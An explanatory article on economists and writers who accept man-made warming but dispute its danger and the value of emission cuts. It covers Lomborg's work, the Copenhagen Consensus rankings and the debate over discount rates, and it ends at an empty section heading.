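# Cost-benefit critics of climate alarm, from the Copenhagen Consensus to the lukewarmers

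## Who were the critics, and what did they dispute?

The cost-benefit critics of climate alarm are a loose group of economists, scientists and writers who accept that human greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet but argue that governments overrate the danger and spend badly trying to avert it. The best known is Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist whose book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* came out in English in 2001. He later founded the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways of improving the world by their costs and benefits. In 2004 they ranked climate policy last. The group also includes the "lukewarmers", who expect human-caused warming to be modest and doubt that strong emission cuts are worth their cost.

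These critics accept that humans are warming the climate, unlike people who call the warming natural, imaginary or, in US senator James Inhofe's word, a "hoax". Lomborg told Sophie Elmhirst in *The NS Interview* (2010) that global warming was real, man-made and important, but not the end of the world. In Scientific American's *Climate Change Will Not Be Dangerous for a Long Time* (2015), the British science writer Matt Ridley described the lukewarm view, that warming is real and man-made but will not be dangerous for a long time, as a third option beside Inhofe's and President Obama's.

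Some opponents think the difference between these critics and deniers matters little. *Something Rotten in the State of Denmark*, a profile of Lomborg by the American environmental group NRDC, treats playing down the harm as a form of denial that is just as bad as any other. A critic writing in The Conversation separated "luke-warmists" from literal deniers but accused both of sowing the same doubt. The distinction is still worth keeping because the two views have to be tested against different evidence. Basic physics and the temperature record are enough to answer deniers, while the critics' case depends on the amount of warming, the damage it does and the costs involved.

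"Alarmism" is the critics' word. It implies that the fear exceeds the evidence, and few people apply it to themselves. Lomborg used it in the title of a February 2026 Los Angeles Times article, *Why the global retreat from climate alarmism is a good thing*. He means the belief that unchecked climate change will probably end humanity, which *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat* (Lomborg, 2024) attributes to some 60% of people in rich countries. Both sides use slanted terms. Judith Curry's 2015 blog post *Lukewarming* quotes two lukewarmers' complaint that the media sort everybody into "alarmists" and "deniers". In the comments, Brandon Shollenberger objected that one lukewarmer's book left no neutral name for anyone who expected more warming than its author did.

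### The four claims

The critics make four claims that need not go together, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

One of the critics' claims is that warming will be modest. This depends on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks, doubling causes roughly 1°C of warming, because the extra gas traps about 3.7 watts per square metre and the planet loses nearly that much more heat to space for each degree it warms. Any further warming comes from feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds change too. Ridley argued in 2015 that climate models overstate these feedbacks. The model runs used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had an average sensitivity of 3.2°C, and Ridley preferred a set of newer studies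 that averaged 2°C.

Another claim is that the damage will be modest, however much the planet warms. In *Clash*, a Scientific American interview from before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Lomborg said that people should trust the IPCC on the physical science. He put the most likely damage at about 1% of future world income, a figure he took from a review by the economists Richard Tol and Gary Yohe. Someone who reasons this way can accept a climate sensitivity of 3°C.

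The claim that emission cuts cost more than they save rests on a comparison between the damage from warming and the cost of avoiding it. Economists make this comparison with integrated assessment models, computer models that combine a simple climate with a simple economy. Each model uses a formula called the damage function to convert a temperature rise into lost income. Economists use these models to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If that value is $50, emission cuts that cost less than $50 a tonne pass the cost-benefit test.

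Cost-benefit results depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists scale down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 1% a year, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as about $370 today. At 4% it counts as about $20, and at 5% as less than $8. Lomborg favoured 4 or 5%, arguing that people's actual saving implies a rate that high. He added that anyone who lowers the rate for climate policy must also lower it for malaria and AIDS, where saving lives now makes later generations richer.

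The remaining claim, that alarm distorts priorities, is mainly about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money. A climate policy may repay its cost and still be a poor choice if another policy repays far more. Lomborg's example was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on rich countries' emissions. For every person the treaty would save from malaria, he said, the same resources spent directly on malaria could save 36,000. Ridley made the point more sweepingly in the Rational Optimist Society's *The great climate climbdown is finally here* in December 2025. He called warming a "moderate inconvenience" and wrote that the scare had cost a fortune and drawn attention away from real environmental problems.

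All four claims concern the likely course of events. Many supporters of emission cuts argue instead for tail-risk policy, which is justified mainly as protection against unlikely but extreme outcomes. If, to use invented numbers, warming had a 99% chance of costing $1 trillion and a 1% chance of costing $500 trillion, the unlikely case would add $5 trillion to the expected loss and the likely case less than $1 trillion. The worry is greatest when the probabilities have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but still much more likely than under a bell curve. Lomborg replied in the same interview that cuts could in principle reduce risk, but that earlier predictions of climate catastrophe had failed and that one can imagine a theoretical disaster for any neglected problem, including AIDS.

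### Who holds which

These critics agree on less than journalists and opponents suggest by grouping them together. Ridley holds all four claims and wrote "I am a climate lukewarmer" in an article excerpted in National Review. He declares an income from leasing land for coal mining and wind power. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also called himself a lukewarmer. He and his co-author Chip Knappenberger argued that models predict too much warming, that talk of worsening weather is mostly myth, and that the way governments fund science rewards alarm.

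Curry, an American climatologist, would join the lukewarmers if she had to choose among three tribes, but she says she belongs to a small tribe of her own that focuses on uncertainty. She wrote that the evidence points towards mild warming but cannot rule out high climate sensitivity or catastrophe. This is a large concession because it leaves the argument from tail risk open.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, fits the label badly. *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, published by Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policy, reports that Pielke accepts that climate change is real. He objects that researchers took a deliberately extreme emissions scenario and treated it as business as usual. His argument does not depend on climate sensitivity or the damage from warming being low.

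The physicist Steven Koonin helped write a review of climate science for the US Energy Department in 2025. Ridley approvingly summarised it as showing slow warming and little measurable change in storms, droughts and floods. In *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies*, on the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) accused Koonin and two co-authors of cherry-picking and ignoring the literature. Two other critics contribute mainly numbers. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, publishes low estimates of climate sensitivity, and Robert Mendelsohn, a Yale economist, stresses in his work on farming how far adaptation can reduce losses.

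An empty cell in the table means only that the evidence in the last column does not settle the point.

| Critic | Warming modest | Damage modest | Cuts cost more than they save | Alarm distorts priorities | Evidence and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjørn Lomborg | in 2001; later defers to the IPCC | yes | yes, for large early cuts | yes | Own words; others call him a lukewarmer |
| Matt Ridley | yes | yes | yes | yes | Own words; uses the label |
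| Nic Lewis | yes | | | | Others' accounts; others apply the label |
| Judith Curry | probably | | | | Own words; half accepts the label |
| Patrick Michaels | yes | partly | | partly | Own words; used the label |
| Richard Tol | | yes | | | Lomborg's use of his review; press applies the label |
| Robert Mendelsohn | | yes | | | General character of his research |
| Roger Pielke Jr. | | | | yes | Others' accounts; opponents apply the label |
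| Steven Koonin | yes | yes | | | Ridley's summary of the joint review |

### Where Lomborg's ideas came from

Lomborg has a doctorate in game theory and taught at Aarhus University in Denmark, but had no training in environmental science. In *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*, Olsen and Andersen (2025) trace his thinking to three American economists.

Julian Simon, the first of these critics, held that scarcity raises prices and that high prices spur people to find substitutes, so resources do not run out in any sense that matters. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the future price of five metals, and won. In 1997 Lomborg, by his own account a left-wing Greenpeace member at the time, came across an interview with Simon in a Los Angeles bookshop and had a group of students try to prove Simon wrong. To Lomborg's surprise, most of the claims held up. Lomborg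 kept Simon's method of judging the state of the world by long statistical trends, but not his view, stated in 1996, that global warming was "barely worthy of consideration".

Lomborg took his climate economics from William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2018 and whose DICE model is the best-known integrated assessment model. Nordhaus treats warming as a cost that users of fossil fuel impose on other people. He argues that markets will not correct it unaided, so governments should tax carbon, modestly at first and then more heavily. Nordhaus weighs climate policy against climate damage, and Lomborg also weighs it against spending on disease, hunger and trade. Olsen and Andersen object that Lomborg omitted the caveats of Nordhaus, who had called his own models "highly speculative".

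Thomas Schelling, a game theorist and nuclear strategist, argued that poor countries protect themselves best against a changing climate by growing richer. He also took an early interest in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, and thought that governments would have to pay for energy research because private firms would not. Lomborg adopted all three positions and recruited Schelling for the Copenhagen Consensus. Lomborg's programme therefore includes a good deal of state planning, unlike Simon's free-market approach. Olsen and Andersen also interpret it as distrustful of democracy, though Lomborg says that he wants to give voters better information.

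### The Skeptical Environmentalist and the misconduct case

The book grew out of four newspaper articles and a Danish volume, all from 1998. The English edition has 25 chapters and 2,930 notes. Lomborg opens by attacking what he calls the Litany, the familiar account of a deteriorating environment, and then argues that people live longer and eat better than ever, that resources will last, and that pollution is falling. In the chapter on global warming, he accepts that humans cause it but concludes that the vast sums planned for reducing it would be badly spent. He estimates that full compliance with Kyoto would delay warming by only six years.

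Leading newspapers praised Lomborg's book, and many scientists attacked it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the most telling criticism of the climate chapter. *Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg* (2003), by the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, summarizes his review. Schneider pointed out that Lomborg gave a range for the cost of climate policy but a single figure, $5 trillion, for climate damage, although estimates in the same sources ranged from net benefits to catastrophic losses. He also faulted Lomborg for citing a disputed theory about clouds as a reason to cut the IPCC's range of warming by a factor of almost three.

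The committees had received three complaints about the English edition in February and March 2002. Their members disagreed over whether the book was science. They consulted no new experts and relied chiefly on reviews in *Scientific American* by Schneider and three other specialists. In January 2003 they ruled that the book, if judged as science, was objectively dishonest because its choice of data was systematically one-sided. They did not find that Lomborg had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence, which Danish rules required for a verdict of dishonesty. But they called the publication "clearly contrary to the standards of good scientific practice". Lomborg protested, in a reply published by Cambridge University Press, that they had reached this view without deciding whether the complaints were correct.

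The Danish science ministry overturned the finding in December 2003. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004), the ministry held that the committees had no mandate to rule on good scientific practice, had documented their ruling poorly and might have applied health research standards to a work of social science. The ministry did not assess the book's scientific merit. In a statement of 12 March 2004, reprinted in Reason's *Case Against Scientifically Honest Bjorn Lomborg Dismissed*, the committees said they would not reopen the case. Lomborg is therefore under no official finding of dishonesty, though Schneider's criticisms have not been officially answered.

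By then Lomborg was also running an environmental institute for the Danish government. He left it in 2004, moved to Copenhagen Business School the next year, and has led the Copenhagen Consensus Center since 2006. The centre has relied mainly on private donations since a new Danish government cut its funding in 2012.

### The word "lukewarmer"

The word "lukewarmer" is older than Ridley's use of it, though several journalists credit it to him, including the columnist Ross Douthat, who counts himself a lukewarmer, in *Neither hot nor cold on climate change*. Brigitte Nerlich examined the word's use in the press in *Lukewarmers*, a 2015 post on the blog Making Science Public, and her readers supplied the earlier history. By 2001 John Daly, a sceptic in Tasmania, had "A Lukewarm View of Global Warming" on his website. The noun appeared on the blog Climate Audit in 2006 and spread after 2008,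 when the blogger Lucia Liljegren defined a lukewarmer as someone who thinks that man-made gases have warmed the world but doubts that the effect will be extreme.

Nerlich found only 35 separate English-language news articles that used the word between January 2010 and April 2015. Ridley had written seven of them and David Rose of the *Mail on Sunday* four, so very few writers brought it from the blogs into the newspapers. In 2010 it appeared mostly in articles about the leaked "Climategate" emails of climate scientists. By 2013 the articles were about climate sensitivity and an apparent pause in warming.

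Bloggers first used "lukewarmer" to describe a view about climate sensitivity alone. Steven Mosher, one of the first to use the word, defined a lukewarmer as someone who would bet that sensitivity is below 3°C. He added a floor of about 1.2°C to exclude people who expect almost no warming. In Ridley's articles the word came to include doubts about the danger of warming and about climate policy, and this wider sense is now the usual one. Not every lukewarmer shared these doubts. Thomas Fuller, who wrote a book defending the position, wanted a carbon tax starting at $12 a tonne and federal limits on large emitters, and argued that the first steps against 2°C of warming are the same as those against 4°C.

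## Why did the Copenhagen Consensus rank climate policy last?

Lomborg's argument about priorities owes much of its authority to a ranking that eight economists drew up in Copenhagen in May 2004. They compared 17 ways of improving the world and ranked the three climate policies last. The main reasons were that they discounted the distant future far more steeply than the climate paper did, and that all three policies called for large cuts in emissions starting soon.

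### How the exercise worked

Lomborg organised the project from his government institute in Denmark, and The Economist co-sponsored it. He described the method in a 2005 Carnegie Council talk, *Global Crises, Global Solutions*. The organisers went through recent United Nations publications, listed 32 large problems and cut the list to ten: civil conflict, climate change, communicable disease, education, financial instability, governance, hunger, migration, trade barriers, and water and sanitation.

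For each problem, the organizers commissioned a "challenge paper" from a specialist, who proposed policies and estimated what each would cost and achieve. Two other specialists, the "opponents", wrote critical notes on each paper. The panel then spent five days questioning authors and opponents and deliberating in private. According to the published results of the Copenhagen Consensus, the panel's task was to find the best ways to advance global welfare, particularly in developing countries, if governments had an additional $50 billion, which Lomborg imagined them spending over four years.

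The authors put forward 38 proposals. Each panellist ranked them separately, and the panel ordered them by median rank. A proposal needed a rank from at least five panellists to count, and only 17 qualified. The panel thought it knew too little about the rest, which included every proposal on education, civil war and financial stability. It also counted only the economic cost of carrying out a policy, not the political difficulty of getting it adopted. This favoured free trade, which costs little to introduce once governments agree to it.

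Eight economists did the ranking. The official results list them as Jagdish Bhagwati, Robert Fogel, Bruno Frey, Justin Yifu Lin, Douglass North, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and Nancy Stokey. Only Fogel, North and Smith were Nobel laureates in 2004; Schelling won his prize the following year. Science (2004) reported nine economists, and the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *The Copenhagen Consensus* also gives nine, four of them laureates. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, mentions that another laureate, James Heckman, withdrew, which would explain both the ninth member and the fourth laureate.

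| Rating | Ranks | Proposals, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1–4 | Control of HIV/AIDS; micronutrients; free trade; control of malaria |
| Good | 5–9 | New farm technologies; small-scale water technology; community-run water and sanitation; research on water use in farming; cheaper business start-ups |
| Fair | 10–13 | Easier migration for skilled workers; infant and child nutrition; fewer low-weight births; basic health services |
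| Bad | 14–17 | Guest workers; optimal carbon tax; Kyoto Protocol; value-at-risk carbon tax |

The panel would have spent $27 billion on HIV/AIDS, $12 billion on micronutrients such as iron supplements, and $13 billion on malaria, mostly for treated bednets. The total was $52 billion, slightly more than the budget. Free trade, in third place, needed almost no public money. The HIV measures were meant to prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010. An observer for The Economist, who sat in on the private sessions, wrote that all four would return at least ten times their cost. In his talk, Lomborg gave a lower figure for malaria, between two and five times the cost.

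### The three climate plans

William Cline, an economist at the Center for Global Development in Washington, wrote the climate paper, which became the opening chapter of Lomborg's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004). Cline favoured stronger action than the Kyoto Protocol required. He started from a 1999 version of Nordhaus's DICE model and changed several assumptions, most importantly by using a much lower discount rate. He also assumed higher emissions and counted costs and benefits over three centuries, because the deep ocean begins to reverse the build-up of carbon dioxide only on that timescale. Without any climate policy, his version of the model projected warming of 3.3°C by 2100 and 7.3°C by 2300.

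Cline's main proposal was an "optimal" carbon tax, set to maximize benefits minus costs. Every country would levy it at the same rate and keep its own revenue. The tax would start at about $130 per ton of carbon (about $35 per ton of carbon dioxide) and rise to about $600 by 2100 and $1,300 by 2200. Emissions would fall more than a third below their expected path within a few years and almost half below it by the end of the century. Cline estimated the present value of the costs at $128 trillion and of the avoided damage at $271 trillion, a return of $2.10 per dollar spent. Even with the tax, the world would warm by 5.4°C by 2300.

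The Kyoto Protocol did less well. Cline modelled it as a permanent cap on industrial countries' emissions at 5% below the 1990 level, with no limit on developing countries. The cap would lower warming in 2300 from 7.3°C to 6.1°C. It would cost $94 trillion and bring $166 trillion in benefits, or $1.77 for each dollar spent. But industrial countries would pay the whole cost and receive only $55 trillion of the benefits, or 58 cents for each dollar they spent. Cline called the treaty better than nothing but not a persuasive answer to global warming.

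The plan that came last was a tail-risk policy. Banks use "value-at-risk" to estimate the most they could lose over a given period, leaving aside only the least likely outcomes. Cline applied the idea to climate sensitivity. Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger had estimated a 90% range for it of 1.0°C to 9.3°C, which left about a one in twenty chance that the true figure was higher. Cline therefore designed a carbon tax to limit the damage if sensitivity turned out to be 9.3°C, although the model's central value was 2.9°C and the usual upper limit was 4.5°C.

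Such a policy is expensive. One reader of Quiggin's review checked Cline's paper and reported that the three plans cost between $94 trillion and $458 trillion. Kyoto would cost $94 trillion and the optimal tax $128 trillion, so the $458 trillion must be for the value-at-risk tax. Its rank does not mean that the panel ignored catastrophe altogether in judging the other two plans, because Cline had kept a damage function in which Nordhaus and his co-author Joseph Boyer included what people would pay to avoid a disaster. They put the chance of a disaster at 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C.

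The panel's only stated reason for rejecting all three plans was that their costs were likely to exceed their benefits. It agreed that governments must address global warming but thought very abrupt emissions cuts were needlessly expensive. Its joint statement did not discuss whether the value-at-risk tax might be worth adopting as insurance, even at an expected loss. The theory of fat tails deals with whether a cost-benefit test can handle that question at all.

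The opponents' critical notes on Cline's paper, written by Robert Mendelsohn and Alan Manne, helped lead the panel to this verdict. DeSmog's *Robert O. Mendelsohn*, a hostile profile, quotes his view that the best response was "to start modestly". He proposed a tax of about $2 a ton that would rise as people learned more about the hazards and the technology. The Economist compared this with about $150 in Cline's optimal plan and reported that the panel preferred Mendelsohn's approach but did not rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. The panel also called for more research into cheaper ways of cutting emissions.

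### The dispute over discounting

Cline and the panel disagreed above all about how much to discount harm that lies a century or more ahead. Cline built his rate from two parts. The "pure rate of time preference" is a discount on future welfare simply because it comes later. He set this at zero, following the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called the practice "ethically indefensible". The other part allows for future people being richer, so that an extra dollar does less for them. Written as a formula:

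discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth in income per person)

The elasticity measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. Cline used 1.5. If income per person grows by 1% a year, his discount rate is 0 + (1.5 × 1%) = 1.5%. After a century of such growth, people are 2.7 times as rich, and at Cline's rate $100 of damage to them counts the same as about $23 today.

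Nordhaus and Boyer set pure time preference at 3% so that their model would match the returns investors actually earn. With an elasticity of 1 and the same growth, their discount rate came to about 4%. The panel used a higher rate. Stokey (2004), in *Ranking the Opportunities*, wrote that every climate proposal had a benefit-cost ratio "well below unity" over 100 years at 5%, a rate she called more standard. Ecoshock's *Copenhagen Consensus*, a page by a critic of Lomborg, also gives the panel's rate as about 5%.

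The gap between 1.5% and 5% matters little over a few years, but it widens quickly with time.

| $100 of damage occurring in | Worth today at 1.5% | Worth today at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $74 | $38 |
| 100 years | $23 | 76 cents |
| 200 years | $5 | about half a cent |

Cline's rate therefore justifies spending thirty times as much as a 5% rate does to prevent harm a century away, but only about twice as much on a health project that pays off in 20 years.

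Cline also tested how much of his result came from this choice alone. He ran Nordhaus and Boyer's model with their emissions and damage figures, and changed only the pure rate of time preference, from 3% to zero. The optimal carbon tax in 2055 rose from $33 to $240 a ton, and the optimal cut in emissions rose from 5–10% to around 50%. Lomborg made a similar point to his Carnegie Council audience, saying that Cline's plans passed the test at a low discount rate, though not dramatically, and failed at 3.5%.

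One serious argument for the higher discount rate is that if governments can earn 5% elsewhere, they could invest the money and leave later generations richer than a cooler climate would. Another is consistency. The Economist's observer noted that Cline's rate was far lower than those in the other challenge papers, and a panel comparing malaria with climate policy had to allow for the difference. Cline answered the investment argument by asking who would keep such a fund going. He thought the machines and buildings bought with it would last 10 to 15 years, while avoided warming would benefit people for two centuries. He added that low-risk US treasury bills had historically paid a real return of about zero, so observed interest rates did not clearly support a high figure.

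These arguments do not settle which discount rate is right, because that depends partly on what the present generation owes to later ones. Economists can work out what follows from each answer, but they have no special authority to choose between them. The panel's rate was within the normal range for public projects, which counts in its favour. Reporting the result simply as "bad", without telling the public that it depended on that rate, is harder to defend.

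Stokey also shortened the period under study. In Cline's figures, the yearly benefits of Kyoto do not exceed its yearly costs until about 2100, or around 2200 for industrial countries. A study that stops in 2100 therefore shows a loss even with a discount rate of zero. At a discount rate of 5%, the cut-off hardly matters because discounting leaves so little of any benefit after 2100.

High discount rates reduce the estimated benefits of the tail-risk plan the most. The oceans delay warming, and the delay grows with climate sensitivity. Cline found a lag of about 50 years between the build-up of gases and the corresponding temperature at a sensitivity of 2.9°C, but about 210 years at 9.3°C. The worst outcomes therefore arrive latest, and a 5% discount rate reduces their present value almost to nothing.

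### The objections of Sachs and Quiggin

In August 2004 the development economist Jeffrey Sachs attacked the exercise in a *Nature* article, "Seeking a global solution". He had headed a World Health Organization commission on health in poor countries and had turned down an invitation to Copenhagen. Sachs liked the idea of expert advice on priorities but thought this project had asked the wrong question of the wrong people and then misreported what they had read. Quiggin made several of the same complaints and also called the project a political stunt designed to produce the result Lomborg wanted.

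Their most important objection concerns the budget. Sachs calculated that it came to $10 billion a year over five years, or 0.03% of rich countries' income. In 2002 rich countries had promised to work towards giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which would have meant an extra $140 billion a year. Sachs argued that so small a budget favours cheap, narrow projects over large, lasting programmes. He pointed to basic health services. Anne Mills, who wrote the disease paper, estimated that a package of these services would return 3.9 times its cost, and she warned that efforts against malaria and HIV would need stronger health services to succeed. The panel ranked HIV first, malaria fourth and basic health services thirteenth.

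Lomborg replied that he would welcome more money, but that with $200 billion governments would just go further down the same list. This answer is fair for separate projects of fixed size, but less so when one project depends on another, as HIV treatment depends on clinics. The panel was cautious because it doubted that weak governments could run large health programmes, and it marked such programmes down for bureaucracy and corruption.

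Science reported that the panel thought Kyoto not worthwhile even with a larger budget, so the budget limit does not explain the "bad" rating for climate policy. Stokey told the magazine that the plans required large spending for benefits far in the future. The budget did make the comparison odd, because $50 billion could not have paid for any of the three plans. Cline's cheapest cost nearly 1,900 times that much. Unlike a purchase, a carbon tax also raises revenue for governments and spreads its costs across the economy. Quiggin objected that Lomborg had treated climate policy as a form of foreign aid, when most of the money would not have come from an aid budget.

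The panel had faced this difficulty with free trade. Some members argued that governments should adopt free trade whatever their budget, since it need not use any of that money. The same could apply to a carbon tax that passes the cost-benefit test. Opportunity cost matters when projects compete for a fixed sum, but a policy that pays for itself outside that sum is better judged by whether it leaves the world better off. By Cline's figures, his optimal tax would leave the world $143 trillion better off.

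Critics also objected to the panel. Sachs complained that it included no natural scientists or public-health specialists and had only one paper and two short notes on each problem. Quiggin named Kenneth Arrow, Joseph Stiglitz, Robert Solow and Amartya Sen as other Nobel economists with long records on growth and development. He wrote that they stood further to the left than the panel and that those who had spoken about climate change supported policies such as Kyoto. Schelling, by contrast, had been the first to argue that money for climate policy would do more good as aid. John Holdren, an environmental policy expert at Harvard, told Science that one could not help suspecting Lomborg of stacking the participants and the questions.

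Lomborg denied this. He conceded that the panel lacked environmental expertise but told Science that other economists had declined his invitations. He answered the complaint that he had asked only economists by saying that the models already included the work of natural scientists. He argued that a climatologist knows about climate and a malaria expert about malaria, but that weighing one against the other is an economist's job. This is a good reason to include economists but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else, because a panel also has to judge whether the estimates it is comparing are any good.

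The Economist's observer defended the panel's independence, writing that "a less biddable group would be difficult to imagine". Cline supported Kyoto, after all, and the eight panellists had rejected his plans without dissent. Quiggin replied in a 2004 post, *Copenhagen Consensus*, that nobody needed to give the panellists orders because Lomborg had only to pick people who already thought alike. The Economist had co-sponsored the event, so its observer was not a neutral witness, but there is no evidence that anyone told the panel what to conclude. Quiggin wrote in 2005 that the panellists had been serious and fair-minded.

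The observer also mentioned a youth forum that heard the same presentations. By Ecoshock's account, its 80 students from 25 countries, mostly in the developing world, ranked hunger first and climate change ninth out of ten, so concern for present suffering was not limited to older economists. However, the students ranked whole problems and did not check Cline's calculations.

Sachs's strongest objection was that, with more time to study Mendelsohn's proposal, the panel might have made headlines for supporting a carbon tax. The panel said it was interested in the proposal, and everyone who wrote on climate for the project wanted some restriction on carbon. Cline had found a return of about two to one for his central plan, and both his opponents, though they wanted a slower start, supported early limits on emissions that would tighten over time. But the public heard that climate policy was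 a bad investment. Quiggin complained that Lomborg then stressed this finding in his articles and gave the panel's favourite projects only a few sentences.

### The rankings of 2008 and 2012, and Best Things First

The second exercise had a budget of $75 billion over four years and a panel of eight, including five laureates. Five of the members had served in 2004. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008) ranks 30 proposals, with vitamin A and zinc for children at the top. Cutting emissions came last again, and combining cuts with energy research came 29th, but research into low-carbon energy alone came 14th. It narrowly missed funding, because the money ran out at number 13, the treatment of tuberculosis.

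The economist Gary Yohe, who had written the main climate paper with three colleagues, quarrelled in public with Lomborg over its meaning. In a joint account, *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe, 2008), the two then agreed that emission cuts alone had failed the cost-benefit test. Yohe and his colleagues blamed the design of that option, in which developing countries did nothing before 2100 and too many of the cuts came early. More cuts in the second half of the century, or earlier participation by China and India, would have pushed the benefits well above the costs. Yohe's team recommended a mixture of emission cuts, early energy research and measures to protect health, which would return 2.7 times its cost.

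Lomborg preferred energy research alone. The panel had taken that option from another economist, Chris Green, who estimated that it might return 11 times its cost. Lomborg reasoned that if research made clean energy cheaper than fossil fuel, every country would switch without a treaty. Yohe and his co-authors answered that research loses much of its value if nobody has a financial reason to use the results. Carbon capture, for example, has no market value while emitting carbon is free.

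The panel never ranked the mixture that returned 2.7, the climate authors' best-scoring plan, although according to the joint account it placed all of their options at the bottom. According to the official results, the panel discarded the version that included adaptation because nearly every other proposal already contained some. It ranked only the version without adaptation, citing a "very poor" ratio for its low place.

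Such rankings also go out of date quickly. On the 2008 list, HIV prevention fell from first place to 19th, and malaria from fourth to 12th. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* attributes HIV's fall to progress since 2004. A problem may rank low only because other people are already paying for the best remedies, even if it matters as much as those ranked higher.

After a 2009 exercise on climate alone, the Copenhagen Consensus returned to a general ranking in 2012, again with $75 billion to spend. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Climate Change* lists separate papers that year on adaptation, climate engineering, emission cuts and new technology, with Richard Tol writing on emission cuts. The panel chose 16 investments, including geoengineering research in 12th place but no plan to cut emissions. The panels had moved from rejecting every climate proposal to accepting research into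 new technology, while their view of emission cuts stayed much the same.

Lomborg's *Best Things First* (2023) has no climate policy among its 12 recommendations. He looked for measures that help the poorer half of the world and return at least $15 for each dollar spent. His choices include tuberculosis treatment, safer childbirth, better nutrition, vaccination, crop research and improved teaching. The 12 together would cost about $35 billion a year. A climate policy could return three or four times its cost and still fall well short of his threshold, so its absence from the book doesn't show that it would lose money.

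### What survives a lower discount rate?

The optimal carbon tax returns $2.10 per dollar at Cline's discount rate, so the "bad" label no longer fits it. Nor does the label fit Kyoto for the world as a whole, though the treaty remains a poor bargain for the countries that would pay for it. Cline's results also depend on his forecast that emissions would reach about 21 billion tons of carbon a year by 2095 without any policy, compared with 13 billion in the Nordhaus and Boyer model. A critic could therefore accept his discount rate and still doubt the exact benefit-cost ratio.

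The top of the list holds up much better under a lower discount rate, which also somewhat raises the value of health projects. Measures against HIV and malnutrition that return ten times their cost or more would stay ahead of a carbon tax that returns about twice its cost. Even basic health services, which the panel ranked near the bottom, return 3.9 times their cost, compared with 2.1 for Cline's tax. Malaria control is less certain to keep a wide lead, since Lomborg himself estimated its return at two to five times its cost. But at either discount rate, a fixed sum donated in 2004 would have done more good if spent on medicine and vitamins than on Cline's plan.

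This comparison applies only to large climate programmes, because the first cuts in emissions are much cheaper than later ones. Under the cost formula that Cline took from Nordhaus and Boyer, a 10% cut in emissions in 2045 would cost 0.03% of world output, while a 75% cut would cost 2.3%. Each percentage point between 50% and 75% costs about 18 times as much as each point in the first 10%. Cline's 2.1 is an average over cheap and expensive cuts, so a small programme would have scored well above it. A year's share of the hypothetical $50 billion was also about 0.03% of world income, and at Cline's discount rate, a climate plan of that size might have competed with the health projects.

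Some climate policy passes a cost-benefit test even at a discount rate close to the panel's. Nordhaus and Boyer discounted at about 4% and recommended a carbon tax of $9 a ton in 2005, rising to $67 by 2100. The 2004 ranking is therefore sound evidence that cheap health measures deserved money first, and that steep early emissions cuts were hard to justify at ordinary discount rates. The panel looked favourably on a modest carbon tax but never ranked one, so the ranking is not evidence against it.

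The value-at-risk tax's last place is the hardest ranking to interpret. A lower discount rate would help this tax more than it would help the other two plans, because the damage the tax guards against comes latest. But choosing a discount rate does not settle how much to spend on protection against a climate sensitivity that has only about a one in twenty chance of being exceeded.

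## Does climate spending take money from health and aid?

The Copenhagen panels divided a hypothetical fund, so money they gave to one cause was unavailable to the others. Real governments have no such fund, and critics who say that concern about climate misallocates resources can mean three different things. Some mean that a dollar spent on malaria does more good than a dollar spent on cutting emissions. Others mean that climate budgets have displaced health and aid budgets, or that attention to climate crowds out attention to poverty. The first claim is a judgement of value and could be true even if climate programmes had never taken money from health programmes. The other two concern what governments and voters have done.

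### Which dollar does more good?

The claim about value has the most support. The Copenhagen rankings support it for small, fixed sums, even at a low discount rate, but the size of the gap is unclear. *Climat et développement* (Messéant, 2026), an article in a French free-market journal, reports the Copenhagen Consensus's own estimates that investments in nutrition, health and education can return $40 to $110 per dollar. These figures are for very good projects, so it would be unfair to compare them with an average climate project.

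Climate projects also vary widely in how much they cut emissions for the money spent. Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found in *Do Climate Targets Affect Lending at the World Bank?* (2025) that ten projects accounted for about half of the emission cuts the Bank expected from its whole portfolio. Those ten cost $2.1 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Bank labelled as mitigation in 2024 alone. Moving money from weak climate projects to strong ones might therefore cut emissions a good deal further without taking money from any other budget.

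Some emission cuts also bring local benefits worth more than they cost. Projects that the Bank classed mainly as mitigation had a median expected return of 23% a year before counting any benefit to the climate, compared with 20% for all climate-labelled projects with comparable figures. Adaptation projects often had lower expected returns. The Bank expected a sea wall in the Marshall Islands to return less than 2% a year, and a coastal project in Côte d'Ivoire to cost more than its benefits were worth. Kenny calls such estimates "more art than science", and many health and education projects have none, so they cannot be used to rank a solar plant against a vaccine.

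### How much of the money could an aid agency move?

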